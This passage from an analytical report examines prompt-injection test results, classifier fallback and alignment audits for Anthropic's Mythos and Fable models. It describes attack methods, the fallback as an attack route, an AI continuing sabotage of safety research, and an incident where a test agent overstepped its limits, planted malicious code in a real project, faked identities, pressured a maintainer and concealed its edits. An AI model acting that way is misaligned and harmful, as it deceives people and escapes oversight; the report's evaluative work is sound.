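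In other respects the tests are harder than real life. Shade can practice on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about their competition, where attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their injection. They treat their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. The comparisons between models in these tests are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

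### Attempts and scenarios

For most of these tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed (the attempt-level rate) and the share of scenarios with at least one success (the scenario-level rate). In coding, the attempt-level rate against Mythos 5 was 0.45% (about 36 of 8,000 attempts), while the scenario-level rate was 20% (8 of 40 scenarios).

The rate that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who plants one instruction on a popular web page gets a single attempt against each of many agents, and the attempt-level rate gives the share of agents that will obey. If an attacker can keep trying to break into one company's agent, the scenario-level rate is closer to their chance of success, because they need only one attempt to work.

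The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its injection safeguards to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attempt-level rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. These safeguards are mainly the probes that inspect what an agent reads. The misuse classifiers that make Fable fall back to Opus were not involved in these tests.

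It would be surprising if a filter made a model easier to attack, and chance is enough to explain the increase. It came from scenarios in which none of the 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and exactly one succeeded with them. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of working each time, 200 attempts will produce at least one success about 18% of the time. A scenario like that can easily have no successes in one run and one in the next, even if the defense hasn't changed.

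Anthropic used a paired permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test randomly swaps each scenario's results with and without safeguards, many times over, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This happened about 45% of the time (p ≈ 0.45), so the extra three scenarios are not evidence that the safeguards did harm. That p-value would fit, for example, five scenarios that broke only with the safeguards on and two that broke only with them off, because seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

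The safeguards still did little for Mythos 5 in coding. Few attempts succeeded against the model, and the probes stopped only about a tenth of those. For Opus 4.8, they stopped 70% of successful attempts, lowering the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%.

### Was Fable 5 the most robust public model?

Mythos 5's scores are the best available estimate for requests that Fable 5 answers itself, so that part of the June claim is sound. But Fable inherits all of the scores, including the 29.7% in the browser, and the claim about its rank depends on how those scores compare with other public models' scores.

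Opus 4.8 was a fairly weak baseline because it resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic left out of the June tables. The next table adds the Opus 4.7 results from the Opus 4.8 card. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, model alone | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.34%, 24 of 40 |
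| Coding, with injection safeguards | 0.41%, 11 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.43%, 10 of 40 |
| Computer use, model alone | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.46%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, with injection safeguards | 0.46%, 3 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.61%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, model alone | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 40.0%, 101 of 129 |
| Browser, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5%, 25 of 129 | 0.5%, 5 of 129 | 4.2%, 16 of 129 |

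The claim is best supported in coding without safeguards, where Mythos 5 did much better than both Opus models. With injection safeguards on, as in most of Anthropic's agent products, its lead over Opus 4.7 in coding disappears. In computer use, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are too close to rank. The difference without safeguards is about 23 successful attempts versus 13, out of 2,800, and Anthropic advises caution because the test had only 14 scenarios.

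In the browser, the claim was wrong for the products at launch, assuming Fable 5 behaved like Mythos 5. With the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Even Opus 4.7 did somewhat better than Mythos 5, although the attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. The result matters more for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because the test measures the safety of products such as Anthropic's Chrome extension, and in June only a small group of vetted organizations had Mythos 5.

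Anthropic doesn't explain why the same kind of safeguard blocked almost everything aimed at Opus 4.8 but let through more than a fifth of the attacks that worked on Mythos 5. One possible reason is that a probe fitted to one model works less well on another. If that is the cause, Fable 5 would have had the same problem as Mythos 5.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 weakened the defense against injection in coding, but would have strengthened it in the browser with the safeguards of early June.

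After the browser results, Anthropic updated its safeguards, and with these on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in any of the 129 environments. Against Opus 4.8, 0.08% of attacks succeeded, all in one environment. If Anthropic put the same safeguards around Fable 5, it would have resisted browser attacks as well as Opus 4.8 or slightly better. But when Anthropic published the card on launch day, it was still "planning to deploy" the safeguards.

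The updated safeguards were probably what Anthropic now calls auto mode, because the July card lists the same scores for auto mode on the same models. Auto mode combines the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the probes always run, but auto mode is optional. Users who leave it off have less protection than the models had in the tests that scored 0%.

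Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 environments, but they could still work in up to 2.3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also built the safeguards after seeing these attacks succeed, so a set of new attacks would be a stricter test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the same perfect score for Opus 5 in July and specifies that the near-immunity applies in Anthropic's own software, so developers who build browser agents on the API can't assume the same protection.

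Any lead Fable 5 had in June was gone by late July. By then, Anthropic had tested Sonnet 5, from a smaller line than Opus, and only 0.93% of browser attacks succeeded against the model alone. The rate for Opus 5 was 3.70%, and it also beat Mythos 5 on the new benchmark of fixed attacks, with 2.0% compared with 2.6%. Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had all been vulnerable in the browser, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were far less so.

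### Same name, weaker resistance

Anthropic described "the Mythos models" as its most resilient, grouping together two models with quite different results. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview and was more capable overall, but it was easier to hijack in three of the four tests. In the browser, attacks on the model alone succeeded five times as often as they had against Mythos Preview, and the number of environments with at least one success rose from 19 to 71, an increase too large to plausibly be due to chance.

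The decline in coding is less dramatic but also probably real. Shade failed in all 8,000 attempts against Mythos Preview with thinking on, but broke 8 scenarios with Mythos 5. If the two models were equally resistant, all eight broken scenarios would belong to the same model less than 1% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged the decline and said it was investigating, though it did not expect the difference to matter much against real attackers. In computer use, the rise from 3 broken scenarios to 4 is too small to show a real difference.

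Greater capability evidently doesn't make a model more resistant to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already reported only a weak link between models' capability and their resistance to attack in the 2025 competition. Each round of training can raise or lower resistance, so a developer has to measure it again for every new set of weights.

The Mythos name therefore doesn't guarantee strong resistance to prompt injection. An organization that switched from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June and used it to browse the web, with the safeguards of the time, would have seen the attack success rate rise from 2.0% to 6.5% of attempts.

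## What did tests of the public version with its safeguards on find?

In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and extended the results to Fable 5. In September 2026 it did the reverse for version 5.1, running the prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1 with the misuse classifiers on. Opus models therefore answered the flagged requests, as they do for users.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first is that Fable is the version most people will use. The second is that Anthropic has tightened security around outside testing as its models have become more capable, and now requires outside testers to keep the classifiers on. Gray Swan, whose attacks Anthropic uses in most of these tests, therefore couldn't test the model without the classifiers.

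The new scores are closer to what users get than the June scores were, but each one combines the behavior of two or three models. Anthropic also published how often a fallback model answered and which model was answering when an attack succeeded, so the models' results can be partly separated. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without the probes that look for injected instructions.

| Test | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share that went to a fallback model | Successes while Fable 5.1 itself was answering |
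|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 0.1% | 23% | 4 of 5 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 95% | None |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | about 64% | None |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 10% | 1 of 2 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | about 16% | 8 of 29 |

Across the five tests, 13 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, but none of these were in coding, where the fallback accounted for every successful attack.

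### Known attacks

The fallback did not visibly worsen results on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, which had grown since July to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. They try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user didn't intend. An attacker's chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. For the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%.

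Fallback models obeyed the attacker in one of the 1,653 runs they answered (0.06%), and Fable 5.1 did so in four of 5,471 (0.07%). Anthropic concluded that fallbacks "do not degrade robustness on this benchmark", but five successful attacks are too few to show that the rates are equal. At 95% confidence, the true attack success rate against the fallback models could be up to about eight times the rate against Fable 5.1.

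The results for Fable 5 are better evidence because more attacks succeeded. Its fallback share was 60%, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that a fallback model answered and 1.43% of those that Fable 5 answered itself. (Both rates are higher than the 0.6% that Anthropic gives as Fable 5's overall rate for a single attempt. An average can't be lower than all its parts, so Anthropic must have calculated the overall rate differently, perhaps by giving each scenario equal weight.)

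The July results also suggest that the fallback mattered little here. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% over 15 attempts without a fallback, and Opus 5 scored 2.0%. In September, Fable 5 scored about two and a half times Mythos 5's July figure, and Opus 5 scored about two and a half times its own. The new scenarios and attacks probably made the benchmark harder for every model.

### Attackers trained on Claude

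Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had much more success in coding. It again got 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In September Gray Swan used an earlier version of Shade and a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's thinking on.

| Model sold to the user | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
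|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against the earlier attacker, both Fable models did worse than Opus 5 and far worse than Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of this gap to the cybersecurity classifier. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests passed from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

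Fable 5.1's score in this test therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. With probes, Fable 5.1 scored 2.05%, nearly the same as the 2.09% Opus 4.8 scored when tested on its own in June, which is consistent with that explanation.

In June, Shade succeeded in 0.45% of its attempts against Mythos 5, tested without a fallback, and broke 8 of 40 scenarios. In September, it succeeded in 9.70% of its attempts against Fable 5, which has the same weights but was tested with its fallback, and broke 31 scenarios. The September success rate was more than 20 times the June rate and close to the 7.03% that Anthropic had measured for Opus 4.8 alone. On this test, Fable 5 users did not get the resistance that Anthropic said in June they would inherit.

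Anthropic changed some of its tests between June and September, so such comparisons need care. For example, the success rate in the browser test fell from 29.7% to 6.04% for these same weights. Anthropic had cut the number of environments from 129 to 110, but even dropping the 19 weakest would have left a rate of at least 17%, so something else must also have changed. The coding comparison is more reliable because the test stayed the same size and Opus 4.8's weakness explains the new score.

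The stronger attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Fable 5 and Opus 5, and in 38 against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and accounted for every successful attack on that model, so Opus 4.8 must have obeyed nearly nine in ten of the attacks it received. Fable 5.1 obeyed no attacks in the 2,826 requests it answered itself, whereas Fable 5 and Opus 5 both obeyed some themselves.

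Anthropic considers this attacker more powerful than those it expects in practice, but will use the stronger version as its main coding test from now on.

Shade's results probably differ from those of the fixed attacks because Shade specializes in Claude models, including some released shortly before Opus 4.8, and may have found weaknesses that Opus 4.8 shares with them. Gray Swan chose the fixed attacks because they work on many companies' models, and Opus 4.8 resists such attacks fairly well.

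### Computer and browser use

In computer use, only two of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded, one against Fable 5.1 and one against the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The fallback share was 10%, so even if the two models were equally resistant, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of two successes was against Opus 4.8. The result is therefore little evidence of which model is weaker. The overall success rate of about 0.07% is an improvement over Fable 5's 2.50%.

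In the browser test, professional attackers' injections were tried ten times in each environment. Of the 29 that succeeded, 20 worked on Opus 4.8, which handles flagged cybersecurity requests, eight on Fable 5.1, and one on Opus 5, which handles flagged biology requests. Anthropic's figures on how often each fallback model took over make it possible to estimate an attack success rate for each model.

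| Model answering | Approximate attempts | Successes | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 5 | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 121 | 20 | 17% |

Attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded about 19 times as often as those that Fable 5.1 handled. The size of this gap is quite uncertain because all 29 successes came from only ten environments, and as few as two could account for the 20 successes against Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

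Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork with the usual injection probes switched off. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### What no successes in 369 attempts shows

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% as long as p is no more than roughly 3/n.

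That limit is about 0.8% for 369 attempts and about 0.1% for 2,826. The first result is therefore compatible with a success rate higher than the 0.45% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5 in June. If Fable 5.1 were exactly as vulnerable as Mythos 5 was, all 369 attempts would fail about 19% of the time, so the lack of successful attempts is no evidence that the newer model is less vulnerable.

These limits are too optimistic, because the attempts aren't independent. Shade makes 200 attempts in each scenario, and a model that resists one attempt will tend to resist similar ones in the same scenario. The 369 answers could come from as few as two scenarios. They could also all come from the nine scenarios in which none of Shade's attempts succeeded and Opus 4.8 never obeyed either.

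The 2,826 answers are much stronger evidence. At 200 attempts per scenario, they must come from at least 15 scenarios. The stronger version of Shade failed against Opus 4.8 in only two scenarios, which can account for at most 400 of the answers. At least 2,426 must come from scenarios in which Opus 4.8 obeyed an attack at least once. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack it handled itself in those scenarios.

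But 15 scenarios is a small sample of the coding work people do. If Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 15 independently chosen scenarios, an attack could still work in up to 18% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

### The classifiers choose who answers

The classifiers sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8 and the rest to Fable 5.1. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 therefore don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them.

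The results for Opus 5 show how much this sorting can matter. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, yet the overall success rate for Opus 5 was at most 3.61%, even with thinking off. Opus 4.8 therefore complied with at most about 6% of the attacks it got from Opus 5, compared with 9.77% of those it got from Fable 5.1. The fallback model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which requests it received or how it received them.

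Sorting could also hide failures by Fable itself. If Fable 5.1 begins to obey a planted instruction by writing code for an attack, the classifier may flag that code, and Opus 4.8, the fallback model, may finish the attack. The tester would then record a success against Opus 4.8, not Fable. Anthropic doesn't report how often classifiers stepped in after Fable had begun to answer, so some of the successes assigned to Opus 4.8 could be of this kind.

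Two comparisons suggest that sorting doesn't fully explain the results. In June, Mythos 5 was tested on all of Shade's coding attacks, with no classifier to remove the suspicious ones, and only 0.45% succeeded. A model with those weights was clearly better than Opus 4.8 at resisting the full mix. If version 5.1 kept that resistance, it would also have resisted most of the flagged attacks in September's earlier test.

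In the other comparison, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 itself answered about 36% of the requests sent to it. If Shade used roughly the same mix of attacks on both products, at least three quarters of the attacks that Fable 5.1 handled itself were of a kind that worked against Opus 5, so it had not received only the harmless ones.

Anthropic could settle the question by running the flagged attacks on Mythos 5.1 without the classifiers. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so the results would show what Fable would have done.

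### Is the fallback a weak point?

Some critics think the safeguard itself has become the easiest route for attackers. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) wrote that "the riskiest-looking traffic gets the least robust model" and that a customer buys the combination of models, not Fable alone. Paddo overstates the evidence by saying that every successful attack ran on the fallback model, and wrongly attributes the browser test's 21 fallback successes to computer use. But the post's main argument fits the coding and browser results.

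paddo also gives the best reply to this criticism. The coding tests resemble cyberattacks, and Anthropic built the classifier to catch such requests, so a high fallback share is what it intended. In everyday use the share is much lower: Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions when Fable 5 launched.

That average mostly covers people who aren't under attack, but the risk of prompt injection depends on how often the classifiers fire during an attack. If the user's own task triggers them, people doing ordinary work will usually keep Fable's resistance, but an attack can move any user to the weaker model if the planted instruction is the trigger.

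The tests suggest that attacks sometimes affect which model answers, but not always. The two versions of Shade attacked Fable 5.1 in the same 40 coding scenarios, but the fallback share was 95% with one and 64% with the other. The users' tasks were the same, so the attacks must have caused the difference. In the browser test, every run contained an attack, but only about 16% of runs fell back.

Ordinary technical work can also trigger the classifiers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of tasks such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design, and paddo notes that none of them involves cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on it, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise safeguards had intervened. Anthropic says the newer cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Fewer blocks should also make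 injection attacks less effective, because more people will stay with the more resistant model.

A product can also do well overall despite its weak point. With probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models against the stronger attacker, at 12.80%. Even without probes, it did much better than Opus 5, because Opus 4.8 obeyed most of the attacks that reached it but Fable 5.1 kept about a third of attacks from reaching it. The probes help a great deal but aren't enough against an attacker with 200 attempts, who still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

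#### Other ways to handle a flagged request

The simplest alternative is to stop without handing the request to another model, as the API does by default. In the test with the earlier attacker, this would have prevented all the recorded successes but left 95% of requests unanswered. An attacker could then disrupt an agent's work by planting text that triggers the classifier, though disruption is usually less harmful than a stolen password.

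Anthropic could also choose a more resistant substitute. One candidate is Opus 5, which did better than Opus 4.8 in the browser and against the earlier version of Shade but offered no clear advantage against the stronger version, with a success rate of 90.93%. Another is the newer Opus 5.5, which Anthropic reports performed at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same set of agent tests, a drawback in a model that would receive Fable's flagged requests.

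Sonnet 5 had the best prompt injection results in coding when probes were off, and none of its requests fell back to another model. It is less capable than the Opus models, so users would get worse answers to legitimate requests. But if Anthropic's main concern is the safety of flagged coding work, Sonnet 5 may be worth trying.

The best substitute model depends on whether a harmful request comes from the user or from a planted instruction, and the cybersecurity classifier can't always distinguish the two. The injection probes could help by identifying the source of a suspicious instruction before the system chooses a model.

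### Less evidence about Mythos

Anthropic ran all of the September injection tests on Fable 5.1 and reported none for Mythos 5.1, the restricted version. Organizations that use Mythos 5.1 therefore have to rely on evidence from the requests that Fable answered itself, which tend to be the least suspicious ones.

Vetted security teams use Mythos largely for work that Fable's classifiers would flag. An agent examining malware, for example, reads files written by an attacker. With the safeguards relaxed, Mythos 5.1 answers such requests itself, but the September results provide the least evidence about its weights on these requests. In the test with the earlier attacker, only 5% of cases show Fable 5.1's own behavior.

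In June, evidence about Fable's fallback was missing. Anthropic filled that gap by testing the product that most people use, but it no longer measured the model alone directly. Testing both configurations on the same attacks would provide both kinds of evidence.

### The fallback in version 5.2

Version 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has different weights from 5.1, so the 2,826 attacks that Fable 5.1 resisted don't show how Fable 5.2 would respond to them.

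However, Fable 5.2 has the same fallback models as in the September tests, so the weaknesses that Shade found in Opus 4.8 are still relevant to its users. How much they matter depends on how often the new classifiers fire during an attack, which can change considerably between versions. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the fallback share was 60% for Fable 5 and 23% for Fable 5.1.

Attacks on ordinary office work may test the main model more than the fallback. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, hides attacks in long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A cybersecurity classifier is unlikely to fire on a request about bonds until the planted instruction appears, so Fable, rather than the fallback, would probably read much of the material.

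Opus 4.8, which stands in for the Fable models on flagged coding requests, was on sale before Fable 5 launched. Attackers can practice on it and have had longer to study it than any of the Fable models.

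## Do refusals, care for users and alignment carry over?

How well Fable resists prompt injection depends heavily on which model answers. The answering model should matter much less in conversations about suicide, eating disorders or child safety, because Fable's extra classifiers screen for other topics, mainly cybersecurity and biology. Fable should therefore answer nearly all of these conversations itself and score about the same as Mythos. Anthropic ran both versions through the same conversation tests in June 2026, so this prediction can be checked.

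### With and without a system prompt

In the single-turn tests, the model receives one harmful or risky request and passes if its reply doesn't help with the harm. The main set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with a goal and a set of tactics, and another Claude model plays that character as the user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

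Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without deployment safeguards and Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback turned on. It also tested Fable 5 with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. Mythos 5 has no score with that prompt because it isn't available in the claude.ai app.

| Test (share of replies or conversations that passed) | Mythos 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, claude.ai prompt |
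|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single-turn | 97.09% (±0.20) | 96.94% (±0.21) | 98.51% (±0.14) |
| Suicide and self-harm, single-turn | 99.67% (±0.22) | 99.34% (±0.30) | 99.95% (±0.09) |
| Disordered eating, single-turn | 97.88% (±0.66) | 97.88% (±0.67) | 99.67% (±0.25) |
| Child safety, multi-turn | 89% (±5) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn | 54% (±14) | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

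Without a system prompt, the two versions match within the margin of error on every test in the table. The multi-turn test on self-harm is weak evidence by itself. Its margin of 14 points implies only about 50 conversations, so the gap between 54% and 58% is a difference of two conversations. A test that small could miss a real difference of almost 20 points. The single-turn results are much more precise, and the two versions match on those too.

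The system prompt made a far bigger difference than the product name. Fable 5 handled about 48 of 50 self-harm conversations appropriately with the system prompt, compared with about 29 without it.

Anthropic achieved this partly by adding instructions against specific faults to the claude.ai prompt. Its experts had found that Mythos 5 often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, although clinicians dispute the practice and research hasn't shown that it reduces the urge. The model also applied diagnoses that users hadn't mentioned, such as depression. The instructions made both faults less common. They were less effective against the model's tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way of coping, which Anthropic may have to address in training.

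A system prompt can hide a difference in safety between two versions of a model. Anthropic reported in September that without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. With the claude.ai prompt, the two models scored 99.53% and 99.54%. The app's scores therefore don't show that a developer using the model without a prompt would get harmful replies to 5.3% of these requests, up from 3.1%. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, the model Anthropic had released just before it, came from questions about illegal drugs. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely.

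A model's score in the same app can also change over time. Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 in claude.ai in June and 99.54% in September. It attributes such changes to routine updates to its tests, though a revised system prompt could also have contributed.

### What this means for developers

If developers build a service for people in distress on the API and write only a short prompt, the service's behavior may be closer to the 58% result than to the 96% one. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards.

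The test conversations are deliberately difficult, and one bad passage can make a whole conversation count as a failure, so the 58% result doesn't mean that Fable fails 42% of distressed users. In its review of version 5.1, Anthropic found that the model's statements validating self-harm always appeared in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human help. But the 58% result shows that the weights alone don't reliably produce the behavior people see in Anthropic's app.

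Anthropic publishes the app's system prompt, so developers can borrow from it, but they should test the result on the model they use. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, scored 92% on the multi-turn child safety test without a system prompt and 85% in claude.ai. The app's prompt also slightly raises the share of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects that Fable 5 refuses, from 0.01% to 0.49%.

Apps that display summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning may expose sensitive material that the model correctly left out of its reply. The summaries contained such material in some tests, including a few on child safety. Anthropic advises developers to limit who sees these summaries if children or malicious users may be present.

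Developers can misread the product names in Anthropic's September tests of malicious agent use. Anthropic treated "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" as interchangeable unless it was comparing prompts. In those comparisons, "Mythos 5.1" meant the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" meant claude.ai with one. The scores labeled "Mythos 5.1" are therefore the relevant ones for a developer who builds on Fable 5.1 without a system prompt.

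### Malicious tasks for agents

Anthropic also measures how often the model, acting as an agent, refuses a user's harmful requests. It ran these tests without the production safeguards, so the scores apply to the weights that Fable and Mythos share.

In one test, the model receives 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, ten times each, such as writing malware or code to overwhelm a website with traffic. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the time, so it complied in about 60 of 610 runs. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the time. The other test has 112 tasks in which the model operates a computer, including surveillance and the distribution of harmful content. Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of these, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. In September, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% on the first test and 85.71% on the second, almost the same as Mythos 5 in June.

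The Claude Code figure is probably too pessimistic for Fable. The requests concern cyberattacks, so the classifiers should catch many of them. Requests that fall back go to Opus 4.8, which refused malicious coding requests more often than Mythos 5 did. Fallback may therefore strengthen Fable's defense against users who ask for malware, although in coding tests it weakened Fable's defense against instructions planted by outsiders.

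The computer-use figure probably applies to Fable with little change. Fable's extra classifiers don't target surveillance or harassment, so Fable itself would handle most such requests. A user would then depend on the model's own refusals and Anthropic's general monitoring.

### How the behavioral audit works

Fixed lists of requests can't cover everything a model might do, so Anthropic also runs an automated behavioral audit. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and tries to get the tested model to behave badly. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and go back to try a different approach. It can also insert harmful statements into the conversation as if the tested model had made them, a technique called prefilling. In some sessions, the tested model controls a real computer in an isolated environment.

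A judge model then scores each session from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as cooperation with misuse, deception of the user and attempts to get around human approval. It scores nearly every session on every dimension, even when the topic makes the behavior unlikely, so the averages are low and mean little in absolute terms. Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

The June audit of Mythos 5 consisted of about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenarios. Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not run the full audit on Fable 5. In the Fable 5 launch post, it inferred that the model would be similarly aligned because it has the same weights as Mythos 5.

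The audit found that Mythos 5 was more vulnerable to prefilling than Opus 4.8, meaning it was more likely to continue bad behavior that it appeared to have begun. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern when it gave models transcripts in which they had already started to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. This tendency is in the weights, so Fable 5 has it too whenever it is the model answering.

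### Does fallback make Fable better or worse behaved?

Anthropic has twice run a smaller audit on the public version with its safeguards on. In June it found that Fable 5 was less open to misuse than other recent public models. In September it found that Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. The tests compared different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
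|---|---|---|
| Public version tested | Fable 5 with classifiers and fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Compared with | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each with classifiers | Mythos 5.1 with all classifiers except those for cybersecurity, and no fallback |
| Scenarios | Attempts at misuse | A broader set, in conversation only |
| Sessions per product | About 440 | About 720 |
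| Anthropic's finding | Fable 5 less susceptible to misuse overall | Fable 5.1 slightly worse on several dimensions |

Fable can be harder to misuse than Anthropic's other public models and still behave slightly worse than Mythos. The June test didn't include Mythos 5, so it can't show whether Fable did better with its safeguards than the model did alone.

The June result is still a little surprising, because more than half of the Fable 5 conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, the model that Fable outperformed. When Opus 4.8 answers in both products, the results should be about the same. Fable's advantage must therefore come from the requests it answered itself or from the switch between models. For example, the switch might interrupt an attacker who was gradually getting one model to comply. Anthropic doesn't separate these effects.

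It does explain the September result, because Mythos 5.1 by itself would have refused some requests that the fallback models answered. Anthropic calls the effect "minor regressions" and reports that Opus 5, which also has a fallback, showed the same pattern.

A small change in the average can hide a larger one in the conversations that fell back. For example, suppose a fifth of conversations fall back and the average score rises by 0.1 points on the ten-point scale. If scores in the other conversations didn't change, the average in that fifth must have risen by 0.5 points.

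The September comparison also changed two things at once. When a classifier stopped Mythos 5.1 on a biology request, no other model could take over the conversation, but when one stopped Fable 5.1, Opus 5 took over, which gave the investigator another chance to get a harmful answer. Some of Fable's disadvantage may therefore come from the conversation continuing, regardless of which model continued it. Testing Fable 5.1 with blocking but no fallback, the API's default, would show whether it does.

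A worse score doesn't necessarily mean more harm, either. The judge mostly records whether a model is willing to give slight help, and the fallback models are less capable than Fable. A reply from Opus 4.8 to a request that Mythos would have refused counts against Fable even if the reply is of little use to an attacker. Mythos 5.1 had a slightly elevated score for forbidden cyberattacks because it lacked the cybersecurity classifiers.

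The launch post's prediction of "similar" alignment was therefore roughly right, at least for version 5.1. However, the fallback, which Anthropic had described in June as an additional layer of protection for agents, made overall behavior slightly worse in the September audit.

### The July 2026 incident

The most serious reported behavior from Mythos 5 occurred in a test with its cybersecurity classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

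On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A Mythos 5 agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

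AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unauthorized actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and no classifiers were running. Those conditions explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but not why Mythos 5 took almost all of the actions. The comparison between models is rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

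#### What it shows about Fable 5

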